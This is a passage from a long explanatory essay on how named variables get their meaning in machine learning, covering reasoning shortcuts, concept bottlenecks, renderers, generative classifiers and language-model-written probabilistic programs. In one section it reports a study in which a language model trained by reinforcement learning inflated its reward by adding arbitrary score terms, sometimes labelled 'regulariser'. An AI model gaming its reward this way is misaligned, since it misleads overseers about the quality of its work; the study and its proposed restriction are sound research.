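Few people who build real systems rely on unlabelled data to determine what a variable means. A common approach is to choose and name the concepts, write down how they determine the answer to some task, and train a neural network on the answers. The hope is that the network can get the answers right only if each concept it learns has the intended meaning. Researchers can test this by comparing the learned concepts with the true ones.

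### Rules on top of a neural network

A neuro-symbolic predictor has a concept extractor that takes an input, such as a photograph from a car's dashboard, and outputs a probability for every combination of concept values. A fixed set of rules then turns the concepts into an answer. Having people mark every concept in every picture is expensive, so developers usually train the extractor only on inputs paired with correct answers, which makes the named concepts latent variables.

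DeepProbLog, one of the best-known systems of this kind, adds up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that lead to an answer:

P(answer | input) = the sum of P(concepts | input) over all combinations for which the rules give that answer

Suppose a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, and may otherwise go. If the extractor gives a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian a probability of 0.2, and treats the two as independent, the probability of "stop" is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. Swapping the 0.9 and the 0.2 also gives 0.92. Training only raises the probability of the correct answer, so it can't favour either assignment of probabilities over the other.

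Other designs combine rules and networks differently. Logic Tensor Networks use degrees of truth instead of probabilities. With the Semantic Loss, a network predicts the answer directly, and training penalises conflicts between its answers and its concepts.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of the field, define reasoning shortcuts formally. Let g be the true values of the concepts in an input, α(g) the values the extractor outputs, and β the rules. The map α is a reasoning shortcut if it is not the identity and

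β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data

A minimal example has two concepts, A and B, and the rule "exactly one of A and B is true". Suppose the extractor swaps true and false for both concepts:

| True values of A, B | Extractor's output | "Exactly one": correct answer | "Exactly one": model's answer | "A and B": correct answer | "A and B": model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
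| false, false | true, true | no | no | no | yes |
| false, true | true, false | yes | yes | no | no |
| true, false | false, true | yes | yes | no | no |
| true, true | false, false | no | no | yes | no |

The model is always right about "exactly one". If someone reuses its concepts for "A and B", the model is right on only two of the four inputs. More training on the first task would not help. Marconato and Teso (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, link shortcuts to the optima of the training loss, so once a model has learned a shortcut, training has no error left to correct.

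The swap is one of 15 shortcuts in this example. An unrestricted extractor can send each of the four true combinations to any of four outputs, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible maps. To keep the answers right, it has to send both "yes" combinations to "yes" combinations, which it can do in 2 × 2 = 4 ways, and the same holds for "no". So 4 × 4 = 16 maps fit the data perfectly, and all except the identity are shortcuts. In general, if the training data cover every combination, an answer shared by M combinations multiplies the number of fitting maps by M^M, which is 3,125 for M = 5.

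If the extractor's output for each of A and B must depend only on that concept's true value, the swap is the only remaining shortcut.

### Pedestrians, red lights and ambulances

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard example of a dangerous shortcut. If the rule is that a car stops for pedestrians and for red lights, an extractor that classifies pedestrians as red lights always gives the correct answer. The same extractor is dangerous in an autonomous ambulance with an added rule that the ambulance may cross red lights in an emergency. During an emergency, it classifies a pedestrian in the road as a red light, so the ambulance keeps going.

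This is a broken link, since both sets of rules and the concept of a pedestrian are sound. The link was wrong from the start, but it did no harm until a rule treated the two concepts differently. Formal verification might not catch the error, because engineers could prove that the vehicle always stops when the variable "pedestrian" is true, and the ambulance would still drive at people.

The same 2023 study measured how often training produces shortcuts. It reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 100 when every prediction is correct. In one experiment, the systems had to add two handwritten digits, but the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. An extractor can then read even digits as odd and odd digits as even, for example by reading a 4 and an 8 as a 5 and a 7, which also add up to 12.

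| Task | System | Score for answers | Score for concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding even or odd digits | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Adding even or odd digits | Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Adding even or odd digits | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Choosing driving actions | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |

Random guessing among ten digits would be right about 10% of the time, so concept scores near zero mean the extractors were consistently wrong. The last row comes from BDD-OIA, a set of real dashcam images with 21 concepts and four possible actions. Concept scores there were better but still poor.

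Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, turned the ambulance story into an experiment. Their suite, rsbench, generates artificial traffic scenes. They trained five kinds of system under the ordinary rules and tested them under the emergency rules as well. One was a concept bottleneck model, which learns the step from concepts to answers instead of receiving rules, and which had concept labels for about 700 examples. Another used CLIP, a large image model that its developers had already trained on other data. The average scores over ten runs were:

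| System | Answers, ordinary rules | Concepts | Answers, emergency rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 80 | 49 | 62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 82 | 46 | 72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 60 | 61 | 45 |
| Plain neural network | 93 | 44 | 47 |
| Network using CLIP | 90 | 43 | 81 |

When the rules changed, the plain network lost 46 points, while the two systems with built-in rules lost 18 and 10. Advocates of explicit variables can cite this gap, but part of the plain network's loss may have nothing to do with its concepts, because it has no rules to replace. The CLIP network has no built-in rules either, yet it lost only 9 points and had the best score under the emergency rules. Pretraining on a large collection of images seems to have helped more here than naming the concepts, much as Brady and colleagues found for new combinations of animals and backgrounds. The concept scores in the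 last two rows are less reliable than the others, because Bortolotti and colleagues had to extract the concepts from the networks with a method that can add noise.

### Learning the rules as well

People supplied the correct rules in all these examples except the concept bottleneck model and the last two networks. If a system also has to learn the rules, a wrong rule can compensate for a wrong concept. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) calls the result a joint reasoning shortcut.

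The researchers first used ordinary digit addition with every pair in the training data. This task has no shortcuts when the two digits are processed separately, and most systems learned good concepts. The next task was to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd. DeepProbLog, which had the correct rule, scored 99 for answers and 43 for concepts. A version that had to learn the rule also scored 99 for answers, but only 7 for concepts, and its learned rule did no better than chance when the researchers gave it the true digits. Many systems used only a few of the ten digit values, because whether a sum is odd depends only on whether each digit is odd.

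To see what happens in new conditions, Bortolotti and colleagues left out of training all pairs in which an even digit comes before an odd one. A system can then reduce each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, and subtract the second from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair. For an even digit followed by an odd one it gives −1, a value that never occurred in training. They trained a concept bottleneck model on this task with different kinds of extra labels:

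| Extra labels in training | Answers on familiar kinds of pairs | Answers on even–odd pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 1 |
| For the rule | 99 | 1 |
| For the concepts | 97 | 40 |
| For both | 97 | 97 |

Concept labels alone recovered less than half of the lost performance, because the learned rule could still be wrong for pairs outside the training data. A fixed rule would have helped, because an extractor that detects only whether each digit is odd still gives the right answer for even–odd pairs if the system adds its outputs, as the correct rule requires. Explicit rules can therefore keep answers correct in a new environment even when the concepts are wrong, provided the new task uses the same rules.

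### When training on answers is provably safe

The overview by Marconato and colleagues attributes shortcuts to four causes, which all appear in the formula for counting them:

number of shortcuts = (number of maps α that the extractor can learn and that satisfy β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data) − 1

The first cause of shortcuts is the rules that determine the answer from the concepts. If the answer is 2A + B, with 1 for true and 0 for false, each of the four combinations of A and B has its own answer, so there are no shortcuts. If the answer is "A or B", three combinations share an answer, so 3³ = 27 maps from true to learned combinations fit the labels, and 26 of them are shortcuts.

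Gaps in the training data are another cause. Suppose a system learns to add digits from only two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It can misread 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6 and still get both sums right, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every shortcut. The first fixes the meaning of 5, which fixes 4, and the second fixes 3, which fixes 2.

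The other causes are a training objective that rewards only correct answers and an extractor flexible enough to learn the wrong map. In the 2023 experiments, systems learned to add two digits from examples covering every possible pair. Of the runs that fitted the data well, between 83% and 100% learned a shortcut, depending on the system. When the extractor processed each digit separately, no run that fitted well learned a shortcut, because the extractor could no longer swap the two digits.

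The formula counts only shortcuts that always send a given combination to the same output. An extractor could also mix several of them, for example by giving "pedestrian" and "red light" half the probability each. Bortolotti and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the count is zero, a system that fits the answers perfectly has learned the right concepts, which rules out mixtures too. The proof assumes unlimited data. It also assumes that the rule layer never gives a more confident answer for a blend of two combinations with different answers than it does for the combinations by themselves. DeepProbLog meets this condition.

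A theorem by Wang and others, also explained in the overview, applies to limited data and systems that run one extractor separately on each of k objects. The extractor can learn the right concepts from answers alone if k copies of one concept always give a different answer from k copies of any other. Addition meets this condition, because 3 + 3 and 4 + 4 differ. "Exactly one of A and B" does not, because two trues and two falses both give "no".

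If the test is passed, the concept error is at most on the order of the answer error raised to the power 1/k. Suppose an extractor misreads a 3 as a 4 in a fraction ε of cases. It then misreads both digits of a pair of 3s in about ε² of cases, which always produces a wrong sum. Few wrong answers therefore imply few misread digits. The guarantee is weak, however, because for pairs of digits an answer error of 1% is compatible with a concept error of around 10%.

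Engineers can count shortcuts before training a system by using a program in the rsbench suite. For a rule about whether an odd number of three concepts are true, the program found 24 maps that fit the training data when the data covered every combination, and 192 when they contained a single example. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. For example, if no rule connects two groups of concepts, a system may be able to swap concepts within one group without affecting the other.

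All these guarantees assume that each input has one correct value for every concept. This is reasonable for digits, but it excludes lumping and open texture, where people have not settled what the correct value is. A count of zero also applies only to the rules and combinations used to calculate it.

### What the remedies cost

The 2023 study by Marconato and colleagues tested several remedies with DeepProbLog:

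| Remedy | Cost | Effect on the concept score |
|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | People have to mark concepts in the training data | Driving: from 39.4 to 60.5 |
| A second task with the same concepts | A second set of answers | Digits: 0.0 with sums, 37.6 with products, 99.8 with both |
| Reconstructing the input from the concepts | An extra network, which is hard to train on real scenes | Even or odd digits: 0.1 with and without it |
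| A penalty for using few concept values | Very little | Driving: from 39.4 to 48.1 |
| Concept labels, reconstruction and the penalty together | All of the above except a second task | Even or odd digits: from 0.1 to 96.2 |

Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but they have to cover enough cases. On the even and odd digits, adding some concept labels alone left DeepProbLog's concept score at 0.1. On the driving task, adding concept labels lowered the answer score from 71.4 to 68.2, and scores for one group of concepts stayed poor because annotators had marked the concepts needed for turning left as absent in many images.

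A second task helps because a shortcut must then satisfy both sets of rules. The overview illustrates this with the sums and products of the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2). Swapping 4 and 5 changes neither the sum nor the product, so the overview is wrong to claim that the two tasks together rule out every shortcut. Adding a pair of 5s would remove that particular swap. People who design a second task should therefore count the remaining shortcuts rather than assume that two tasks are enough.

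Reconstruction prevents an extractor from merging two concepts, because the model could not redraw a 2 and a 5 correctly if both had the same value. It does not prevent the extractor from swapping two concepts, because a swap loses no information. Combining remedies was also unreliable. The combination in the last row raised the concept score to 98.5 for Logic Tensor Networks but only to 47.2 for the Semantic Loss.

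The more recent *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) reduces labelling to one example per concept. According to the overview, this can remove as many shortcuts as full labelling if the concepts form well-separated clusters inside the network. That is plausible for digits, but the overview lists the method as failing to remove all shortcuts on the driving images. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) instead changes the connection between the network and the rules. It matches each output of the network with exactly one logical statement, which reduced shortcuts on several digit tasks compared with methods that pass on probabilities.

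If some shortcuts remain, a system can at least assign uncertain probabilities to its ambiguous concepts. A method called bears trains several extractors, usually five to ten, rewards them for learning different concepts that still give the right answers, and averages their outputs. If one extractor classifies pedestrians as red lights and another does the reverse, the average is uncertain about both, while all of them classify green lights the same way. People can then label only the uncertain concepts.

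An ordinary extractor often can't express this uncertainty, because it treats concepts as independent. Suppose A is true and B is false, but the system can't rule out the swap. It should give "A only" and "B only" a probability of 0.5 each. If the concepts are independent, giving A and B a probability of 0.5 each also gives "both" and "neither" 0.25 each, so the system assigns only 0.5 to exactly one being true, when it should assign 1. A newer method, NeSyDM, represents the dependence in a single model, and its uncertainty estimates are at least as good as those of bears. Neither method removes the ambiguity, and both find only meanings that the training answers leave open. If a link breaks later because the world has changed, the extractors may all be wrong in the same way.

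### Training with concept labels

A concept bottleneck model is normally trained with concepts that people have labelled, such as the colour of a bird's bill. A network learns to predict the concepts, and a simple final layer learns to predict the species from them. Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether this helps when the background changes. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of scene, then changed the scenes for the test. A black-billed cuckoo, for example, appeared on a forest path in training and in a coffee shop in the test.

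The bottleneck models made fewer errors than standard networks. A standard network can learn to identify cuckoos by the forest paths in their pictures. But many species have black bills, and their training pictures have many backgrounds, so a forest path is a poor guide to bill colour. The lower error is good evidence that labelled concepts can resist one kind of distribution shift. Koh and colleagues called the test a toy experiment and stressed that the benefit depends on which concepts people choose. If only cuckoos had black bills, the concept "black bill" would be as closely tied to forest paths as the species is.

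Labels also don't guarantee that a concept carries only its own meaning. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) discusses concept leakage, in which information about one concept gets into another that seems unrelated. Suppose a network gives "black bill" a value of 0.95 on a forest path and 0.85 everywhere else. Both values count as true, so the concept matches its labels, but the final layer can use the difference to detect the forest. When the backgrounds change, the predicted species may change too, even though every concept still looks correct.

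Measuring concept accuracy therefore isn't enough to detect leakage. The variable would also pass Armstrong's test for a symbol, because it still predicts the colour of the bill well. Marconato, Passerini and Teso show that leakage is a failure of disentanglement, meaning that the variable changes when something other than its own concept does. One could look for leakage by changing the background while keeping the bird the same.

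Later studies of distribution shift are less favourable than the bird experiment. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) describes several ways a bottleneck can fail. A change in the raw input can alter the concept scores (a broken link). The list of concepts can be incomplete, so that no final layer could work in both the old and new conditions (a missing variable). Even if the concepts are sound, the final layer can fail when they occur in new proportions.

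*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measured the first kind of failure by corrupting images at five levels of severity and comparing the active concepts before and after. In a standard bottleneck model without human concept labels, the overlap fell quickly as severity increased. A version that represents concepts in a different geometry kept an overlap above 0.7 even at the highest severity, on a scale where 1 means the active concepts are identical. The stability of named concepts therefore depends heavily on how the network represents them.

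*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) compared bottlenecks with standard classifiers under gradual changes to the image and direct changes to the concepts. It concludes that bottlenecks move the sensitivity to a different place without being more robust in general. Whether this helps depends on the disturbance, the similarity of the classes and the number of concepts. This agrees with the critics' view that explicit variables relocate the problem, although the study concerns disturbed inputs rather than concepts whose meaning is unsettled.

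Being able to edit concepts by hand could still help. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) tested this on photographs in which an object's surroundings changed, such as beds that appeared with cats in training and with dogs in the test. The researchers set misleading concepts to zero without retraining the model. Average accuracy after this edit was 0.831 for their model, whose final layer is nonlinear, and 0.781 for a bottleneck with an ordinary linear layer. Their model still recognised 82% of the bed images, while the linear model's accuracy fell sharply. A person could find and remove the misleading concept in both models, but the linear model could not reliably recognise beds from the remaining concepts.

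## Experiments with hand-written probabilistic models

In a concept bottleneck or a neuro-symbolic predictor, training determines how each named concept connects to the picture, so a name can end up attached to the wrong thing. People can prevent this by writing the observation model themselves. For pictures, this model can be a renderer, a program that draws a scene from a list of objects and their positions. Experiments with such programs provide some of the strongest evidence for explicit variables, although later work has narrowed several of the comparisons with deep networks.

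### Running a renderer backwards

To interpret a photograph, an inference routine tries many sets of latent values, renders each one and favours those whose rendering resembles the photograph. Researchers call this inverse graphics.

Suppose a depth camera, which measures distances instead of colours, points at a box. The only latent variable is Position, the box's distance from the camera, and all distances up to 200 cm are equally likely beforehand. Each reading has a 0.9 chance of falling within 1 cm of Position and a 0.1 chance of falling anywhere in the range, because something may get in the way. The probability density of a reading, per centimetre, is then:

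within 1 cm of Position: 0.9/2 + 0.1/200 = 0.4505
anywhere else: 0.1/200 = 0.0005

If the readings are 80, 80.5 and 140 cm, a Position of 80 has likelihood 0.4505 × 0.4505 × 0.0005, while a Position of 140 has 0.0005 × 0.0005 × 0.4505. The first is 901 times as large, so the routine places the box at about 80 cm and treats the third reading as stray.

When Position is 80, the renderer always draws a box 80 cm away, so training can't give the variable another meaning. The impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues doesn't apply because the observation model is fixed. Swapping the meanings of "pedestrian" and "red light" would also fail, since the renderer would draw a person where the photograph has a traffic light. The only remaining ambiguities arise when the renderer produces the same image from different variable values. For example, turning a plain can about its axis doesn't change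 its depth image, so the angle can't be inferred from that image.

### Handwritten characters

In *The Omniglot challenge* (2019), Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum review three years of work on a test they published in 2015 together with a handwriting program, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL). BPL represents the concept of a character as a small program that builds the character from primitive pen strokes (*Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Given one picture of an unfamiliar character, BPL looks for strokes that could have produced it. "Stroke" means a movement of the pen because the code uses strokes to draw.

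The test uses characters from 50 alphabets. A system receives one image of a new character and has to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet, drawn by someone else. It can learn about handwriting in general from other, "background" alphabets. Lake and colleagues report these error rates:

| System | 30 background alphabets | 5 background alphabets | 30 alphabets plus artificial characters |
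|---|---|---|---|
| People | at most 4.5% | | |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.0% and 4.3% (two versions) | |
| Simple convolutional network | 13.5% | 23.2% | |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% | 6.0% |
| Attentive recurrent comparator | | | 1.5% |

When trained on fewer background alphabets, BPL lost about one percentage point of accuracy, while the prototypical network's error rate more than doubled. But BPL had also learned from recordings of people drawing, whereas the networks had only the finished images. Its advantage disappeared when the attentive recurrent comparator was also trained on rotated and distorted characters. Among models trained without such additions, BPL still held the record six years after its publication, according to *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021). The hand-written structure seems to have substituted for a large amount of extra data.

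Lake and colleagues object that recognition was only one of five tasks. BPL could also draw new examples of a character it had seen only once, and judges could tell its drawings from human ones only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By 2019, no other system had attempted all five tasks.

### Finding objects in three dimensions

*3DP3* (Gothoskar, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2021) applies the same approach to household objects on a table. Its program represents each object's shape as a grid of small cubes, each full or empty, and learns the shape from five depth images. The latent variables for a scene are each object's pose (its position and orientation) and which objects rest against which others. A renderer produces the depth image for a given scene, and a formula much like the one for the box scores how well it matches the observed image. To infer the scene, the program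 makes random changes to the poses and contacts, and accepts or rejects each change according to its effect on the scene's probability.

The first experiment used 2,949 real images. 3DP3 started with estimates of where the objects were from DenseFusion, a neural network, and refined them. 3DP3 was within half a centimetre more often than DenseFusion for 17 of the 21 objects, and less often for three. For a bowl, 3DP3 succeeded 93% of the time and DenseFusion 50%. With a tolerance of two centimetres, the two systems were about equal for most objects.

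The second experiment used 2,000 synthetic images with unfamiliar viewpoints and arrangements, and 3DP3 no longer started from DenseFusion's guesses. Averaging the published results for five objects gives these success rates at a tolerance of one centimetre:

| Scene | 3DP3 | DenseFusion | Robust6D (another network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object on a table | 100% | 55% | 25% |
| Two objects in a stack | 91% | 48% | 22% |
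| Object partly outside the picture | 82% | 15% | 2% |
| Object partly behind another | 68% | 52% | 10% |

These differences are large, but synthetic images suit a program that is itself a renderer. Gothoskar and colleagues also told every system which objects were present, so no system had to recognise them. DenseFusion did better than 3DP3 on two of the five objects in the last kind of scene. 3DP3 was also about 20 times slower.

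Learned systems have since improved greatly, and handling new objects is no longer a special strength of hand-written programs. *BOP Challenge 2023 on Detection, Segmentation and Pose Estimation* (2024) reports that the best method in a public competition reached an accuracy of 85.6 on objects it had trained on, up from 56.9 in 2017. In *BOP Challenge 2024 on Model-Based and Model-Free 6D Object Pose Estimation* (2025), the best method for objects absent from training was only 4% behind that 2023 method, though it took 24.9 seconds per image instead of 2.7.

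The learned systems still used explicit models, however. The 2023 competition supplied a three-dimensional model of each new object. *FoundationPose* (2023), which led the ranking for new objects that November, gives renderings of the object to networks that refine and select poses. Pose is still a named variable, and the renderer relates it to the image. In 2024, locating objects in the image, the step before estimating their pose, was 35% less accurate for new objects than for familiar ones.

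*3D Neural Embedding Likelihood* (Zhou, 2023) is a hybrid that adds learned image features to a probabilistic scene model. It matched the best systems on the real images that 3DP3 had used and was more robust in difficult cases. *Bayes3D* (2023) learns new objects and locates them in real time without a neural network.

### Predicting the picture from the label

An ordinary, discriminative classifier learns the probability of a label given a picture. A generative classifier learns the probability of a picture given each label, then applies Bayes' rule. The Animal network works this way, but the observation model can also be a deep network. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained such classifiers on five standard tests of distribution shift. They used diffusion models for images and a small language model for text, trained every system from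 scratch, and did not use the shifted data to choose settings.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Shifted" accuracy is measured under new conditions or on the group of cases where a system did worst, such as birds against an unusual background. The discriminative figure for shifted data is the highest achieved by the four discriminative methods compared, three of which aim to counter shortcuts or imbalance.

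| Test | Standard, familiar data | Generative, familiar data | Best discriminative, shifted | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and backgrounds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| Hair colour of celebrities | 92.4 | 91.2 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| Satellite images | 51.1 | 62.8 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| Toxic comments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

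The generative classifier came first on all five shifts, though by only half a point on hair colour, and it lost more than ten points on familiar comments. Li and colleagues argue that it succeeded because it had to model the bird as well as the background, whereas a discriminative network has little left to learn once it can classify most training pictures correctly from the background.

The Animal network shows why this can help. Suppose shape matches species with probability 0.999 and colour with 0.99. For a white animal with a cat's shape, Bayes' rule gives "cat" a probability of 0.91, because shape is the more reliable sign. If the two reliabilities were swapped, the probability would be 0.09 and the model would classify the animal by its colour instead.

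Li and colleagues found the same dependence in a simulation with one intended feature and one shortcut that was right 90% of the time. When the intended feature varied little within each class, a simple generative classifier gave the shortcut almost no weight after 16 examples, while a discriminative one needed thousands. When they made the intended feature four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse on both familiar and shifted data. Generative classifiers therefore rely most on the most consistent feature, which may not be the intended one. In Armstrong's example of black cats and white dogs, consistency doesn't distinguish "cat" from "black".

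This is good evidence for modelling how causes produce observations, but weak evidence for writing the model by hand, since people supplied only the labels. Training from scratch also ruled out the large-scale pretraining that had helped ordinary encoders in Brady and colleagues' experiments. A diffusion classifier also has to run its network many times for each possible label, which Li and colleagues say takes too much computation to be practical.

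### Programs written by a language model

A hand-written model covers only the variables its authors thought of. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) responds to the wide frame problem by having a language model write a new probabilistic program for each question. The language model translates the question into code with placeholders, describes relevant background knowledge in English, lists the variables and their dependencies, and writes a program that defines them all. A standard inference algorithm then calculates the answer.

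The same language model chooses the variables and, under a separate prompt, scores the candidate lists. The last check is only whether the program runs.

Wong and colleagues tested the system on short stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. The questions were about athletes' strength, their effort or accuracy in particular matches, and future results. In the hardest version, other people had added remarks that the researchers had not planned for, such as mentions of injuries and energy drinks. There the programs' answers were much closer to those of 20 human participants than the same language model's were, whether it answered directly or reasoned in words first. On the biathlon stories, the two approaches did about equally well.

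Wong and colleagues compared the results with people's judgements because the stories had no true answers. The comparison shows that the programs use variables much as people do, but not that the programs or the people are right. The language model, Llama-3.1-70B, is also weak by the standards of late 2026. Wong and colleagues expected stronger models to improve both the direct answers and the programs.

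In one of the published programs, a variable fails to capture what a participant said. The participant described a canoeist as a newcomer with far fewer hours on the water than the others. The language model wrote a variable for an inexperienced racer that is true only if the athlete's effort and strength are both below set thresholds, so a strong, eager beginner can't count as inexperienced. The variable has a sensible name and the program runs, but the definition leaves out how much the athlete has practised.

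Sometimes the system lacked a concept altogether. It could represent remarks such as "Kai was fast until he rolled his ankle in match 4" only after the researchers added an example of temporal order to its prompt. It could recombine the ideas in its examples but struggled to invent new ones.

Scoring the programs against data is a less reliable improvement than it seems, because a program can be written to inflate its score. Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write programs that explain three coin flips. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the program assigned to the data. A fair-coin model gives each of the eight outcomes a probability of 1/8, for a score of −2.08. But the programming language lets a modeller add an arbitrary term to the score.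 Adding 10 raises the score to 7.92 without explaining the data any better, and the "probabilities" of the eight outcomes then sum to about 22,000 instead of 1.

Programs whose probabilities did not sum to 1 appeared by the fifth training step in both runs. Some scored as high as the researchers' limit of 20, and some had labels like "regulariser" on the extra term. Such terms remained fairly rare, appearing in about 4% of valid programs. To prevent them, Karwowski and colleagues designed a restricted language in which a program must use each data point exactly once and can't add free terms. They proved that every program in it gives a proper probability distribution over the data. They also estimate that 62% of 1,163 existing Stan models would fit similar rules with little or no change. The restriction stops programs from inflating their scores this way, but it doesn't ensure that variables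 match their names, so the faulty definition of inexperience could still satisfy it.

### Programs that predict a game

In program-based world models, a language model writes code that predicts what will happen next. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, have it write hundreds of small Python programs, each for one regularity, such as "a player who touches a skull dies". The system combines their predictions by multiplication:

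P(next observation | history) ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × …

Each pᵢ is one program's prediction, and fitting the weights θᵢ to recorded play reduces the influence of bad programs. A program that gives all outcomes the same probability doesn't affect the result.

An agent planning with PoE-World reached the key in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a notoriously hard Atari game, after a demonstration of under a minute and at most 3,000 further steps of play. It also reached the key in a rearranged version with more enemies and ladders. None of the other methods scored in either version, not even a standard deep reinforcement-learning method with 20 million steps. In separate planning tests, PoE-World succeeded in five of nine attempts on the original and four of nine on the new version. At *Pong* it lost by about 12 points on average, whereas the deep method won by 17 after 20 million steps.

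The new versions rearrange familiar kinds of object, so they test new combinations rather than new concepts. People also chose the variables. The language model writes laws about each object's velocity and visibility, but a separate detector extracts the objects from the game. The detector was unreliable, so Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to patch it by hand for each game, which made testing on the full set of Atari games infeasible.

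They also deliberately avoided hidden variables. If the model gained a new one, such as how long the player has been falling, every small program would receive a different input and might need changing. Their programs therefore work from the full history of observations. This weakens the claim that people can repair an explicit model one variable at a time, because adding a shared latent variable may not be a local repair, even if changing a law is.

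People also supply much of the vocabulary in related systems. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025) starts from a written description of the game and recorded play. Its programs helped a search algorithm beat a leading reasoning model, even at newly invented games. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) infers how hidden states behave without observing them, but it is given the list of possible states. *Mind-Studio* (2026) relies on a file that describes each game's layout, actions and conventions. These systems' good results show that language models can write laws for given variables, which is easier than finding the right variables.

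### A hidden cause that nobody wrote down

In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (September 2026) studied whether a network can form a stable latent variable by itself. They trained 45 tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models, with 4,051 parameters each. The training text came from three contexts with separate alphabets. In each context, a cause with two values influences two effects, and the text gives one symbol for the cause and one for each effect, in random order. An effect matches its cause with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context.

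If each effect matches the cause with probability 0.8, one positive effect should raise the odds of a positive cause from even to 4 to 1, and a second should raise them to 16 to 1. If the effects disagree, the odds should be even. In one context, the researchers never trained the network to predict the cause after both effects, so it had to apply the method from the other two contexts.

In all three contexts, the network's internal activity moved in the same direction for evidence of a positive cause and in the opposite direction for evidence of a negative one. This direction showed only which value the evidence favoured. A later normalisation step made the signal stronger after two matching effects than after one. When Mohammadpour and Franke pushed the activity along this direction, the predictions for the cause and for the missing effect changed together, about as Bayes' rule requires.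 In the context with the omitted cases, however, the network gave two matching effects too little weight, so the odds rose less than they should have.

A network can therefore have stable latent variables that aren't explicit, at least in a simple case. This is also a small example of the discovery discussed in the 2022 exchange on interpretability, that of a network carrying out Bayesian inference on variables nobody had labelled. But the conditions were favourable. The cause was often visible in the training text, all three contexts had the same structure, and the strength of each link stayed the same between training and testing. Mohammadpour and Franke also knew which variable to look for, because they had designed the process that produced the text. They add that the exact causal role of the "cause" can't be determined from the data, and that the results don't transfer directly to large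 models.

### Where a renderer's guarantee ends

Writing the observation model by hand fixes what a variable means inside the program, but the variable stays grounded only where that model matches how the sensor behaves. Suppose a drinking glass replaces the box at 80 cm, with a wall at 120 cm behind it. Depth cameras often measure through glass, so the readings might be 120, 120.4 and 80. The same calculation as before then favours a Position of 120 over 80 by a factor of 901. The program now gives the wall's distance as the value of Position, although the code still defines Position as the object's distance.

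Someone who knows about glass can add transparency to the renderer without changing what the variable Position means. This is an advantage over a network in which nobody knows what to change. But it depends on people understanding how the variable produces the observations, as they do for positions and pen strokes. To write the corresponding code for "death", someone would first have to decide how the word applies during heart surgery.

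## Named variables in medicine, epidemiology and psychological testing

Doctors, epidemiologists and psychologists have used named variables for heart disease, epidemics and intelligence for decades, although nobody can write a renderer for any of them. During that time, the patients, viruses and generations they studied changed. They publish their definitions and measurements, so readers can often trace how a variable failed, how people noticed and whether they could fix it.

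### Total cholesterol

*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) describes a hypothetical case in which researchers conclude from an observational study that high cholesterol causes heart disease, and recommend diets that lower it. They don't know that total cholesterol has two components, LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. Different low-cholesterol diets change the two in different proportions, so experiments with these diets give conflicting results. Unlike MYCIN, which had no variable for illness, this example has a variable for cholesterol, but that variable combines two components with opposite effects.

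Suppose each extra unit of LDL raises a person's risk of heart disease by 0.02 and each extra unit of HDL lowers it by 0.03. Raising total cholesterol by 10 units then changes the risk by +0.2 if the increase is all LDL and by −0.3 if it is all HDL. If the increase is six units of LDL and four of HDL, the risk stays the same. Spirtes and Scheines call an intervention ambiguous when, as here, it sets a variable's value without determining the underlying causes.

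Their own numbers use only high and low levels of each component:

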